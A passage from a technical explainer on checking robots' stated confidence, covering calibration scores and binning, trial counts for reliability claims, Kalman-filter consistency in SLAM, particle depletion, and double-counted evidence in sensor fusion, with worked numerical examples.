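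The log score is also proper, but it penalizes confident failures more heavily. The penalty for each trial is −ln(c) if it succeeds and −ln(1 − c) if it fails, where ln is the natural logarithm. The arm's average penalty is 0.611, compared with 0.573 for always stating the base rate of 0.74, so the base rate does better on this score too.

If the arm had stated 0.99 instead of 0.95 on those 100 grasps, with the same results, its Brier score would be about 3% higher, at 0.2005, but its log score would be 21% higher, at 0.739. As Zollo and Zemel explain, the Brier penalty for one trial can't exceed 1, while the log penalty for a failure grows without limit as the stated probability approaches 100%. A single failure at exactly 100% makes the average log score infinite, regardless of the results of the other 199 grasps.

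The choice between the Brier score and the log score depends on the use. Consider a robot that fails once in 100 grasps but estimates that it fails once in 1,000. Its expected Brier score is 0.00998, against 0.00990 for an accurate estimate, a difference that no realistic test would detect. Its expected log score is 0.070, against 0.056. The log score is more useful when rare failures do the most harm, but a few trials can dominate it, including trials in which someone recorded the wrong outcome.

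### How the choice of bins changes the answer

Real robots usually state many different values, such as 0.913 and 0.887, so an engineer has to choose how to divide them into bins. That choice can change the ECE even if the robot stays the same. If the engineer puts the 0.75 and 0.55 grasps into one bin, their average stated probability is 0.67 and their observed success rate is 0.66. The overconfidence at 0.75 and the underconfidence at 0.55 nearly cancel, and the ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.07.

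Narrower bins hide less error but add more error from chance. ECE counts every gap as positive, so random deviations from the diagonal add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated robot that stated the same values as the arm on 200 grasps would have an average ECE of about 0.034. If a calibrated robot always stated values close to 0.8, its ECE over 200 grasps would be about 0.05 with five equal bins and about 0.10 with 20. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) attributes the error in estimated ECE to both binning and limited samples, and concludes that the estimate can be too low or too high.

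In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the problem by simulation. They constructed a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence values were distributed like those of a real image classifier, drew 200 cases, and computed the calibration error with 15 bins of equal width. Over a million repetitions, the estimate was systematically far above the true value of zero. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased estimates. Neural networks tend to assign high confidence to most cases, so with equal-width bins, nearly all cases fall in the top bin and only a handful fall in each of the others.

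The best number of bins grows with the number of trials, but it also depends on the unknown calibration curve. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number that minimises their upper limit on the bias. Roelofs and colleagues propose starting with two equal-count bins and adding more as long as each bin's observed success rate is at least that of the bin below it. This rule assumes that success rates rise with confidence, which is plausible for the image classifiers they studied but false for a robot that becomes more confident after knocking over the bottle.

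A simple simulation can check whether chance explains the measured ECE, without a special estimator. For each recorded trial, a computer randomly draws a success or failure using the stated probability of success, then calculates the ECE of these simulated outcomes. Repeating this a thousand times shows what ECE a perfectly calibrated robot would get with the same stated probabilities and bins. In the example, the measured ECE of 0.09 is far above the typical simulated value of 0.034, so chance is a poor explanation. An ECE of 0.04 from the same number of grasps would not have been evidence of miscalibration.

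In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) deal with the upward bias by splitting the record. They fit a correction on four fifths of the cases and apply it to the remaining fifth, repeating this until every case has been held out once. The estimate of the average gap depends only on whether the correction moves a stated number up or down. If it moves the arm's 0.95 down, each failure among the held-out grasps adds 0.95 to the total and each success subtracts 0.05. With 18 failures and 82 successes, the average is 0.13, the same gap as in the table. If the correction points the wrong way by chance, the contribution is negative on average. The method therefore tends to understate the calibration error, which makes a high result harder to dismiss.

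They tested it on outcomes simulated from 176 real classifiers, so they knew the true calibration error. Most methods that fit and score on the same cases overestimated this error in 69% to 98% of the runs. The versions that used held-out cases did so in 13% to 34%. Ordinary ECE with equal-count bins still estimated the average gap about as accurately as their default method. The classifiers used tabular data and had at least 915 test cases each, so the comparison doesn't show which method is best for 200 grasps. For a small robot test, equal-count bins and the simulation check are probably enough.

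### Errors that cancel between groups

A bin's success rate can match its stated probability even when that probability is wrong for every object in the bin. Suppose the 60 grasps at 0.75 consisted of 30 dry parts, of which the arm held 27, and 30 oily parts, of which it held 15. The bin's success rate is 70%, only 5 points from the stated value, but the estimate was 15 points too low for dry parts and 25 points too high for oily ones. It would badly mislead a workshop that handles only oily parts.

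The remedy is to repeat the count for groups that matter to the user, such as materials, lighting conditions or work shifts. Calibration within every group on a list is called multicalibration, and it is a much stronger requirement than ordinary calibration. The constant forecast of 0.74 also fails it if any group has a different success rate.

Checking many groups makes it more likely that some will show an error by chance. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated cases, such as a scientific paper awaiting a decision, in which the researchers know the exact probability of each outcome because they wrote the rules that generate it. When they ran a multicalibration test on these exact probabilities, the true error was zero, but the test gave a positive error at every sample size they tried. The test looks for the largest weighted gap across about 50 groups and ten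 bins, and with that many combinations some gap will always appear by chance. The false error shrinks as the sample grows. Someone with only 200 grasps should therefore pick two or three groups before looking at the results, and run new trials if searching further turns up a surprise.

### How many trials a claim needs

Many robot tests have only ten trials per task. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses language models to design training tasks for robots, gives the Wilson intervals for ten trials. Eight successes are compatible with a true success rate of 49% to 94%, and ten successes with a rate of 72% or higher. So if a robot estimates a 90% chance of success, ten trials can't show whether its true rate is 90% or 75%.

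Detecting moderate overconfidence takes far more trials. If a robot states 95% but succeeds 90% of the time, a test with the usual settings (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the error) needs roughly 185 trials, all at that stated probability. Comparing two robots is even harder because both success rates are uncertain. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per robot. *VoLo* ran 42 trials per system on a real robot, found heavily overlapping intervals for the variants of its own system, and made no claim about which variant was better.

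In a simulation, Roelofs and colleagues could reliably detect miscalibration with fewer than 500 cases only if it was larger than 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 cases. They spread the stated probabilities evenly from 0 to 1 and looked for an error in the curve as a whole. The arm's error is easier to detect because half of its trials share one stated value, and because 18 failures is far more than the five there should be.

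Claims of very high reliability have their own arithmetic. Suppose a robot states "at least 99%" and a test produces no failures at all. If the true success rate were exactly 99%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 299, so it takes 299 trials without a failure to support the claim at 95% confidence. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, give the general formula,

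N = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(required success rate).

At 95% confidence, a robot must complete 59 trials without failing to support a claim that it succeeds at least 95% of the time, 299 for at least 99%, and 598 for at least 99.5%. One failure during the test for 99% raises the requirement to 473 trials. At the same confidence level, a robot that has completed 20 trials without failing could still fail up to 13.9% of the time, and after 50 such trials up to 5.8%. These limits are approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

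Ivrissimtzis and colleagues tested software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. They chose its decision threshold after seeing the results, so that the software would pass, and they acknowledge that this can make it look more reliable than it is. The same problem arises if an engineer searches a robot's record for a confidence level above which nothing failed. The formula then no longer supports the 99% claim, and the chosen level needs a fresh set of trials.

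The formula also assumes that trials are independent and equally likely to fail. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. For example, a camera that is slightly out of place one afternoon can make every grasp that afternoon more likely to fail. Suppose the 200 grasps came from 20 setups of ten grasps each, and the outcomes within a setup had a correlation of 0.2. By a standard correction, they would give as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 71, independent grasps. Spreading the same number of grasps over more setups would give more information. Even 299 successful grasps of one mug on one table support a claim only about that mug on that table.

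Researchers are trying to use fewer real trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses sequential tests, which let an experimenter check results as they come in and stop early without raising the rate of false conclusions. It also replaces success and failure with more detailed scores. These help compare two robots, but an engineer still has to test a stated probability of success against actual successes and failures. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real trials with many simulated ones to calculate an interval for a robot's average real performance. A calibration test would need such an interval at each confidence level, and each level has only some of the real trials.

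## Test a robot's position uncertainty

A position estimator is consistent if its actual errors are as large as its reported covariance implies. A tester checks for this instead of counting successes, as in the grasping example, because a position estimate doesn't succeed or fail. If the errors are larger than that, the estimator is overconfident, and any collision probability that a planner calculates from the covariance will be wrong too.

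### How the robot calculates its covariance

Many robots track their position with an extended Kalman filter (EKF), a program that repeatedly predicts the position, compares the prediction with a measurement and corrects it. *Exploiting Symmetries to Design EKFs with Consistency Properties for Navigation and SLAM* (Brossard, Barrau and Bonnabel, 2019) traces the method to the Apollo programme and says it is still widely used in industry.

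Suppose a robot in a corridor estimates that it is 10 m from the door, with a variance of 0.05 m², and then drives 1 m farther away. In the prediction step, the filter moves the estimate to 11 m and adds, say, 0.04 m² to the variance because the wheels may have slipped. The variance is now 0.09 m², so the standard deviation (its square root) is 30 cm.

Next, the robot measures its distance from the end wall, which is 20 m from the door. The predicted distance is 9 m, but the laser scanner reads 8.7 m. The difference, −0.3 m, is the residual. If the scanner's error also has a variance of 0.09, the residual should have a variance of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

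Half of that variance comes from the position estimate, so the update step corrects the estimate by half of the residual. The estimate moves to 11.15 m and its variance halves to 0.045 m². The robot reports this position with a standard deviation of 21 cm, and the cycle starts again.

In general, x is a list of numbers such as position and heading, and P is its covariance matrix:

Predict: x ← f(x, u), P ← FPFᵀ + Q

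Measure: z = y − h(x), S = HPHᵀ + R

Update: K = PHᵀS⁻¹, x ← x + Kz, P ← (I − KH)P.

The function f predicts the new state from the movement u, and h predicts the measurement y. Q and R are the engineer's figures for the noise in the movement and in the sensor. F and H are matrices of slopes, which are how much each prediction changes when x changes slightly. The real relationships are curved, because a small error in heading sends the robot along a different line. The EKF linearizes each curve, which means replacing it with a straight line that touches it at the current estimate.

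The residual z doesn't appear in the formula for the covariance P, so if the scanner had read 5.7 m instead of 8.7 m, the robot would have moved its estimate much further and still reported a standard deviation of 21 cm. The covariance describes the error the robot should expect if its model and noise figures are right, not a measurement of its actual error.

### Compare the errors with the covariance

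The direct test needs the robot's true position, or ground truth. This is always available in a simulation. With real robots, a motion-capture system can supply it. In a public dataset that Brossard and colleagues used, motion-capture cameras tracked five small robots to about a millimetre.

The standard measure is the normalized estimation error squared (NEES),

NEES = eᵀP⁻¹e,

where e is the difference between the true and the estimated position. Suppose a robot on a flat floor reports a standard deviation of 0.2 m in each of two directions and is actually 0.6 m away from its estimate. The NEES is 0.6² / 0.2² = 9. If the errors follow a bell curve and the covariance is right, the NEES in two dimensions stays below 5.99 in 95% of cases, and it reaches 9 in only about one case in 90.

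The matrix P⁻¹ makes the result depend on the direction of the error. If the robot had reported standard deviations of 0.2 m across the corridor and 0.6 m along it, an error of 0.6 m across would still give 9, but the same error along the corridor would give 1.

One value of 9 is weak evidence, because a consistent estimator will occasionally produce a value that high. Over many runs, the average NEES of a consistent estimator equals the number of dimensions, here 2. With 50 independent runs, the average should lie between about 1.48 and 2.59 in 95% of such tests. An average above this range means the robot is overconfident, and an average below it means the robot reports more uncertainty than it has. The runs must be separate drives, because a robot that is 0.6 m off now will probably be about 0.6 m off a tenth of a second later.

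Some papers divide the NEES by the number of dimensions, which makes the ideal value 1 and the limits in this example 0.74 and 1.30. The two versions are easy to confuse. An average of 1.9 is close to the ideal value of 2 if the NEES is undivided, but if it has been divided, 1.9 means that the squared errors are nearly twice as large as the robot's reported uncertainty implies.

An average can also hide a few very bad runs or let errors in heading and position offset each other. It therefore helps to calculate the NEES separately for heading and position, and to count the runs that fall outside the 95% limit. About two or three runs in 50 should fall outside it.

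### Test the residuals when the true position is unknown

A robot at work has no ground truth, but it can compare its residuals with the size the filter predicts. The test value is zᵀS⁻¹z, where z is the residual and S is its predicted covariance. In the corridor, this is 0.3² / 0.18 = 0.5, well below the 95% limit of 3.84 for a single measured quantity.

If the filter's model is right, successive residuals are close to independent, so one drive can provide many tests. For 100 measurements of two quantities each, the average normalized squared residual should lie between about 1.63 and 2.41. The residuals themselves should average close to zero. If the scanner keeps reading less than predicted, something is biased, even if each residual is small.

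*A Right Invariant Extended Kalman Filter for Object based SLAM* (2021) uses a simpler check to discard bad measurements. The robot observes the position and orientation of household objects, and the filter discards an observation if any of its six residuals exceeds three standard deviations. On one of four real recordings, this cut a standard EKF's position error from 20 cm to 1.1 cm. On another, it raised the error from 1.2 cm to 1.5 cm, possibly because an overconfident filter predicts residuals that are too small and so discards good measurements that would have corrected it. The proportion of discarded measurements therefore belongs in the test results, since residuals calculated only from the accepted ones will always look reasonable.

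Passing the residual test doesn't prove that P is right, because the test checks only the sum of position uncertainty and sensor noise. In the corridor, suppose the correct variances are 0.09 for position and 0.09 for sensor noise. A robot that uses 0.01 and 0.17 gets the same total of 0.18, so the test doesn't detect that its position variance is nine times too small and its noise variance is too large. Some position errors don't affect the residuals, and these matter most when a robot has to make its own map.

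### Why mapping robots become too sure of their heading

In simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), a robot builds a map while working out its position in it. The filter's list x holds the robot's heading and position and the position of every landmark. Without GPS or a compass, all measurements are relative to the robot. If the robot and the whole map turned by 5° together, every measurement would stay the same. The measurements therefore can't reduce the uncertainty about this common rotation, and the residuals can't reveal an error in it.

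A standard EKF reduces this uncertainty anyway. Take a robot that stands still and measures the same landmark twice. Before the first measurement, the filter places the landmark 10 m away. At this distance, a common rotation by a small angle a (in radians) shifts the landmark sideways by 10a metres, and slopes calculated there correctly treat that combination of turn and shift as invisible. After the first measurement, the filter moves the landmark to 10.2 m and calculates new slopes, which treat a sideways shift of 10.2a as invisible. A shift s that escapes both measurements must satisfy

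s = 10a and s = 10.2a,

which is possible only if a = 0. According to the filter's arithmetic, the two measurements together have ruled out any rotation. The reported heading uncertainty shrinks, although neither measurement contained any information about it. One such pair has a small effect, but a robot takes thousands of measurements.

*An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (Barrau and Bonnabel, 2016) states that, in the general case, the rotation stays invisible only if the filter's successive corrections to the robot and landmark positions cancel exactly. With noisy measurements, the probability of that is zero.

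Researchers took several years to find this cause. In 2001, Dissanayake and colleagues proved that the reported uncertainty of a map falls steadily towards a limit. This seemed to show that the method was sound, but *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (Sansoni and Tosetti, 2025) points out that the proof covers only the ideal linear case. Also in 2001, Julier and Uhlmann published a counterexample. According to *Affine EKF* (Song, Zhao and Huang, 2024), it showed that the reported covariance ends up too small whether the robot moves or stands still, although this becomes apparent only after a long time.

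Bailey and colleagues then found in simulations that better approximations of the curves didn't prevent the problem. It disappeared when they calculated the slopes at the true positions, but a real robot doesn't know those. G. P. Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis later traced the fault to the heading with an observability analysis, which identifies the changes that leave every measurement unaffected. Two-dimensional SLAM has three such changes, two shifts and one rotation of the whole scene, but the standard EKF treats the rotation as if measurements could detect it.

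### Two ways to repair the filter

One kind of repair changes where the filter calculates its slopes. The simplest version always uses the first estimate of each position, so both equations above read s = 10a. This works badly if the first estimate was poor. The observability-constrained EKF instead chooses points that minimize the expected approximation error while keeping the rotation invisible. Song and colleagues object that both versions introduce another error because they no longer calculate the slopes at the current estimate.

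The invariant EKF keeps the current estimate but defines the error differently. For each landmark, it subtracts the shift that the heading error alone would cause. If the whole scene turns by 0.01 radians, a landmark 10 m away moves 10 cm. The filter subtracts those 10 cm, leaving a landmark error of zero. At 10.2 m it subtracts 10.2 cm, which again leaves zero. A common rotation therefore produces the same error at every estimate, so successive measurements no longer give conflicting information about it. Barrau and Bonnabel prove that the filter's calculated information about the common rotation can never increase.

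The NEES values below come from simulations with 50 runs each. They are divided by the number of dimensions, so the ideal value is 1. Song and colleagues simulated a 473 m drive among 50 landmarks. In *A Right Invariant Extended Kalman Filter for Object based SLAM*, the robot circled six objects 25 times.

| Test | Standard EKF | Observability-constrained EKF | Invariant EKF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, robot position and heading | 1.29 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
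| Song and colleagues, landmarks | 1.46 | 1.22 | 1.01 |
| Object-based SLAM, robot position and heading | 1.34 | not tested | 1.06 |
| Object-based SLAM, object orientation | 3.60 | not tested | 1.15 |

For a robot that moves in three dimensions (six numbers for position and orientation), the average of 50 runs at any one moment should lie between about 0.85 and 1.17. Both standard filters exceed the upper limit. A value of 1.29 means that the errors are typically about 14% larger than reported, which many users could accept. The value of 3.60 for object orientations is more serious, because it means the errors are almost twice as large as reported.

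These are averages over simulated drives of a few hundred metres, and the fault grows with time. In one of Barrau and Bonnabel's runs, the standard EKF's reported heading uncertainty shrank while the actual error moved outside the 99% band. They count the observability-constrained filter as consistent, but its NEES varied between 1 and 1.7, sometimes exceeding the upper limit of about 1.24 for 50 runs in three dimensions. Even an EKF with slopes calculated at the true positions showed the same range. The invariant filter stayed close to 1.

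The repairs also make the estimates more accurate, because an overconfident filter gives new measurements too little weight. In Song and colleagues' test, the position error was 0.57 m with the standard EKF and 0.45 m with the invariant EKF.

A consistent filter can still be less accurate than an overconfident one. In another simulation by Song and colleagues, all the landmarks lay at the same known height. An invariant filter that did not use the known height had a nearly perfect NEES of 1.03 and a position error of 1.17 m. The standard EKF, which did use it, had a smaller error of 0.99 m but was overconfident, with a NEES of 1.61. Their own filter, which adapts the invariant idea to cases like this, had a NEES of 1.04 and an error of 0.73 m. A supplier's figure for NEES or position error alone is therefore not enough to judge a filter.

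The simulated filters used exactly correct noise figures, which real filters lack. On a real robot, a repaired filter can become overconfident again if its noise figures are wrong, if it misidentifies landmarks, or if it counts repeated sightings of one object as independent evidence.

### Why approximation errors push the covariance down

The heading problem affects only robots without an outside reference. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (Jiang, Shi and Moura, 2024) argues that Kalman filters tend to understate their errors whenever the measurement is a curved function of the state. The filter computes the gain K that would minimise the error if its approximations were exact, then reports the error that would remain in that case. The approximations aren't exact, so the actual error is larger.

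Suppose the variance before a measurement is 1 and the best possible gain, 0.5, would reduce it to 0.5. Because of approximation errors, the filter uses a gain of 0.6 half the time and reports a variance of 0.28. The other half of the time it uses 0.4 and reports 0.68. The errors in the gain average to zero, but the reported variance averages 0.48, which is lower than the actual variance of 0.52 that either gain produces.

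Jiang and colleagues' proof assumes that the approximations are right on average. They justify this by arguing that an engineer who knew of a bias would subtract it. The result is a tendency with exceptions, and they give a numerical example in which the filter overstates its uncertainty.

They also warn that better sensors make the problem worse, because the approximation error becomes a larger share of the total. Song and colleagues' figures fit this. Halving the landmark measurement noise reduced the standard EKF's position error from 0.62 to 0.57 m but raised its NEES from 1.17 to 1.29. Someone who upgrades a robot's laser scanner should therefore repeat the consistency test.

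A common countermeasure is to multiply the covariance by a fixed factor, which an engineer has to tune for each application. Jiang and colleagues instead recalculate the approximations after each update, calculate how the chosen gain actually changed the variance, and undo the update if it did harm. In their simulations of four kinds of Kalman filter in five applications, their method often reduced the errors by several orders of magnitude. The largest reductions came when measurement noise was small.

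### How a particle filter loses alternatives

A particle filter represents uncertainty with many complete guesses, called particles, about where the robot is, so it needs no slopes or covariance formula. In SLAM, each particle also includes its own map. After every measurement, the filter weights the particles by how well they fit it, then draws a new set in which good guesses appear several times and poor ones disappear. The spread of the particles is the reported uncertainty. AMCL, the localization program in the first section, works this way on a known map.

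The repeated drawing can produce false certainty. Suppose a building has two identical corridors and half of the particles are in each. The measurements fit both equally well, so the split should stay even. But every random draw changes it a little, and a corridor that loses its last particle can't regain any. With 100 particles and independent draws, all the particles end up in one corridor after about 140 rounds on average. The robot then reports its position to within a few centimetres, but there is a 50% chance that the reported position is in the wrong corridor. The residuals look normal even when it is, because the corridors are identical.

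Sansoni and Tosetti call this particle depletion and describe it as equivalent to the EKF's overconfidence. They name two improvements. FastSLAM 2.0 uses the latest measurement when it places new particles, so fewer are wasted. GMapping adds a rule for when to redraw particles, to avoid unnecessary draws. Both slow the loss of alternatives, but neither can prevent it with a finite number of particles.

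A user can check for depletion without ground truth by running the filter several times on the same recorded drive with different random numbers. If the runs end with different position estimates and each estimate has a small uncertainty, those uncertainties are too small.

### Did benchmarks teach the field to ignore covariance?

*The SLAM Confidence Trap*, a position paper, argues that SLAM researchers have largely stopped asking whether their uncertainty estimates are right. Sansoni and Tosetti describe this change in three steps. Early systems were filters, which represented uncertainty by a covariance or by the spread of their particles. Researchers then turned to optimization, which adjusts the whole recorded path at once to fit all the measurements. A popular software package for this, g²o, takes measurement weights from the user but doesn't check whether they reflect real noise levels.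 Finally, two influential benchmarks appeared in 2012, TUM RGB-D for indoor scenes and KITTI for driving. They made trajectory error, the distance between the estimated and the true path, the usual measure of success.

The criticism of the measure is sound. Two systems with an error of 10 cm get the same trajectory score even if one reports a standard deviation of 10 cm and the other 1 cm. The usual calculation also rotates the estimated path to fit the true one before measuring the distance between them, which removes the heading error that the EKF understates. Sansoni and Tosetti cite a 2022 survey in which SLAM systems are still judged mainly by accuracy on datasets such as KITTI. Even *A Right Invariant Extended Kalman Filter for Object based SLAM*, whose purpose is consistency, reports the NEES for its simulations but gives only trajectory errors for its real recordings.

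The evidence that optimization itself causes the problem is weaker. Brossard and colleagues compared several filters with iSAM, an optimization method, in 1,000 simulated runs. iSAM and their invariant-type filter had the best NEES, and the standard EKF was inconsistent. Sansoni and Tosetti say that iSAM can recover exact covariances on demand. They also acknowledge that the EKF's covariance was unreliable, so the field didn't abandon a reliable measure of uncertainty.

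Sansoni and Tosetti's main quantitative evidence is a graph of how often publications mention terms for filters, optimization and uncertainty. The share that mentions uncertainty falls after 2010. Researchers may have neglected the topic, or the field may have grown and taken on other subjects. A word count can't show whether a system calculates a covariance or whether the covariance is right. Sansoni and Tosetti don't run a consistency test on any current system, so their statement that modern systems are accurate but "probabilistically inconsistent" remains a hypothesis. Some systems may instead report no covariance at all, which is harder to mistake for certainty than a covariance that is too small.

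Their opening example, false GPS signals that lead aircraft off course, also needs a different remedy from the one they propose. A covariance is calculated on the assumption that nobody has falsified the sensor's readings. A residual test can catch a sudden jump in the signal, but an attacker who shifts the reported position slowly enough can keep every residual within its limits. Detecting such a slow shift requires a second, independent source of position.

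The benchmarks already contain the true paths, so researchers could calculate a NEES for any system that outputs a covariance. A buyer can ask the supplier for that figure and how many separate drives it is based on. If the system outputs no covariance, the buyer can record the robot's position errors at surveyed points on the site where it will work and use their spread as the error bound.

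## Check whether the same evidence was counted twice

A robot driving past a chair may photograph it a hundred times. Its software runs a detector on every photo and combines the results into one probability that the object is a chair. This probability can be far too high even if the detector is well calibrated on single photos, because a hundred similar photos don't contain a hundred times as much information as one.

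### When multiplying the odds is right

The usual method works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. For each new frame, the software multiplies the current odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that frame is if the object is a chair than if it is something else.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds and the detector outputs 70% in each of ten frames. Each frame then has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Multiplying the ten ratios gives odds of (7/3)¹⁰, about 4,800 to 1, or a probability of 99.98%.

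This is right only if the frames' errors are independent given the truth, meaning that once you know what the object is, an error in one frame doesn't help you predict errors in the others. Ten photographs of a chair will tend to agree because they all show a chair, and that agreement is harmless. Errors from random camera noise are roughly independent in this sense. But if a coat on a stool looks like a chair from the doorway, it will look like one in every frame taken from there. If all ten frames repeat the same view and the same error, nine of them add no evidence and the probability is still 70%.

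Most real cases lie in between. If the ten frames came from two independent viewpoints, and the frames from each viewpoint merely repeated each other, the odds would be (7/3)², a probability of 84%.

Software can also count the base rate more than once. A detector trained on scenes where one object in ten is a chair has that rate built into its estimates. If it gives an object a 30% chance of being a chair, the image has raised the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, and ten independent frames like it would make a chair almost certain. Software that starts from even odds and multiplies by 3/7 ten times gets 0.02%. It should divide each estimate's odds by 1/9 before multiplying.

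A user can test for repeated counting without knowing the formula by parking the robot in front of an object for which its estimate is uncertain, keeping the scene unchanged, and logging the combined probability for a minute. A small early rise may be legitimate, because extra frames average out camera noise. If the probability keeps climbing towards 100%, the software is probably counting one view many times.

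### Why calibrated images can produce an overconfident map

A semantic 3D map divides space into small cubes, called voxels, and gives each one a probability for every class of object. A neural network assigns class probabilities to every pixel of an image, and the map combines the probabilities from all the pixels that show the same voxel. *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (Correia Marques, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) tested how well calibrated such maps are and compared four simple rules for combining the probabilities. The percentages below come from applying the rules to an object with two possible classes.

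| Rule | Method | Ten frames at 70% | Nine at 70%, one at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Bayesian update | Multiply the probabilities | 99.98% | 17% |
| Histogram | Count each frame's top class as a vote | 100% | 90% |
| Naive averaging | Average the probabilities | 70% | 63% |
| Geometric mean | Multiply, then take the tenth root | 70% | 46% |

The Bayesian update is the most widely used of these. In the last column, one very confident frame outweighs the other nine. Small errors also add up. Correia Marques and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs 51% from each of 50 nearby viewpoints, which the Bayesian update turns into 88%. Averaging would still give 70% if the ten frames really were independent, which would be too low.

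The experiments used ScanNet, a collection of indoor 3D scans, and two networks, Segformer for colour images and ESANet for colour and depth. The researchers calibrated the networks with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a fixed number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the predictions less confident. They first chose the temperature that gave the best-calibrated image predictions, then the one that gave the best-calibrated finished map. The table shows the calibration error on 100 test scans with the Bayesian update.

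| Network | Temperature chosen for | Error in images | Error in map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segformer | no scaling | 0.124 | 0.451 |
| Segformer | images | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Segformer | map | 0.546 | 0.176 |
| ESANet | no scaling | 0.187 | 0.292 |
| ESANet | images | 0.159 | 0.294 |
| ESANet | map | 0.656 | 0.177 |

Calibrating the images barely changed the map. Calibrating the map improved it a lot but made the images much worse. The ten-frame example shows why. A temperature of 10 turns 70% into 52%, which is too low for a single frame, but combining ten such frames gives 70% again. But the right temperature depends on how often the robot sees each object. With 100 repeated frames, the same temperature gives 99.98% again, so a temperature fitted to one robot's routes may fail on a robot that looks at each object for longer.

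Unlike ordinary ECE, these errors are calculated separately for each true class and then averaged over classes. Correia Marques and colleagues do this so that common classes don't dominate the result. Even a calibrated map can score badly on this measure. If 70% of voxels are chairs and the map labels every voxel a chair with 70% confidence, it is calibrated, but its error is 0.3 for chairs and 0.7 for everything else, or 0.5 on average. The figures are useful for comparing methods, but 0.451 doesn't mean that the map's probabilities were off by 45 percentage points.

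Across all combinations of rule and scaling, the Bayesian update was among the worst calibrated, and averaging generally did well. Using a separate temperature for each class often greatly reduced accuracy. The researchers also trained their own rule, GLFS, which can fall anywhere between multiplying and averaging. It weights each pixel by its predicted class, distance and viewing angle, and it usually beat the other methods on either accuracy or calibration. In the conference version, Correia Marques, Zhai and colleagues (2024) add that it needs only 525 learned parameters.

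They also claim that better-calibrated maps help a robot find objects, but the evidence is weak. In 500 simulated searches, an agent with an averaged map succeeded 60.4% of the time, against 59.6% for the original agent. The difference is four searches, and each rate has a standard error of about 2 points.

Another approach assigns part of the belief about each map cell to "don't know". *Uncertainty-aware Semantic Mapping in Off-road Environments with Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (2024) reports the lowest Brier scores among the continuous 3D mapping methods it compares. But Dempster's standard rule for combining such beliefs also assumes that the sources are independent, so including a "don't know" share doesn't by itself prevent double counting.

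### Combining position estimates of unknown dependence

Position estimates can also count the same evidence twice. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists three situations in which the dependence between estimates is often unknown: combining tracks from separate filters, exchanging estimates in a network, and reusing an old map.

Suppose two warehouse robots, A and B, independently estimate a pallet's position along an aisle, each with a variance of 1 m². The inverse variances of independent estimates add, so when A sends B its estimate, B's inverse variance becomes 1 + 1 = 2, which correctly gives a variance of 0.5 m². B then sends the result back, and A treats it as new information, although half of it came from A. A's inverse variance is now 1 + 2 = 3. Two more messages raise B's to 5 and A's to 8, so A reports a variance of 1/8 m², or a standard deviation of 35 cm. Its actual standard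 deviation is 73 cm, because there were only two measurements.

Covariance intersection is a cautious rule for such cases. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with covariances P₁ and P₂, it calculates

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂),

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make P as small as possible. The two weights add up to 1, so the rule averages the information instead of adding it. For the pallet, the result is ω + (1 − ω) = 1, and the variance stays at 1 m² however many messages the robots exchange.

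Covariance intersection then never reports too small a covariance, however the estimates depend on each other. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states that this guarantee requires that neither input understate its own error. Covariance intersection therefore can't correct an estimate that was already overconfident, such as one from a filter that has gained false information about its heading.

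The drawback is a loss of precision. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates this with two estimates of variance 1, as in the pallet example. If they are independent, the robot could justify a standard deviation of 71 cm but reports 1 m. With ten independent estimates, it could justify 32 cm but would still report 1 m. A planner that has to avoid everything within those bounds may find no route.

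Covariance intersection does better when the estimates are precise in different directions. Suppose A has a variance of 1 m² along the aisle and 9 m² across it, and B has the reverse. Assuming independence would give 0.9 m² in both directions. Covariance intersection gives a more cautious 1.8 m², which is much lower than each robot's larger variance and somewhat higher than its smaller one.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) calls the bound "very conservative" in one of its numerical examples and proposes planning for the worst possible correlation instead. Tracking where information came from is better still, if the system allows it. When B's first reply arrives, A can subtract its own contribution (2 − 1 = 1) and add only the rest, which gives the correct variance of 0.5 m².

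### Does "resolved" mean correct?

Repeated views can also help a robot find its mistakes. *Remember with Confidence* (Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone, 2026) presents UQ-DAAAM, a memory system from MIT that looks for disagreement between descriptions of the same object. A vision-language model describes each object from about three views. In one example, it described a chimney as a CCTV camera and as a squirrel.

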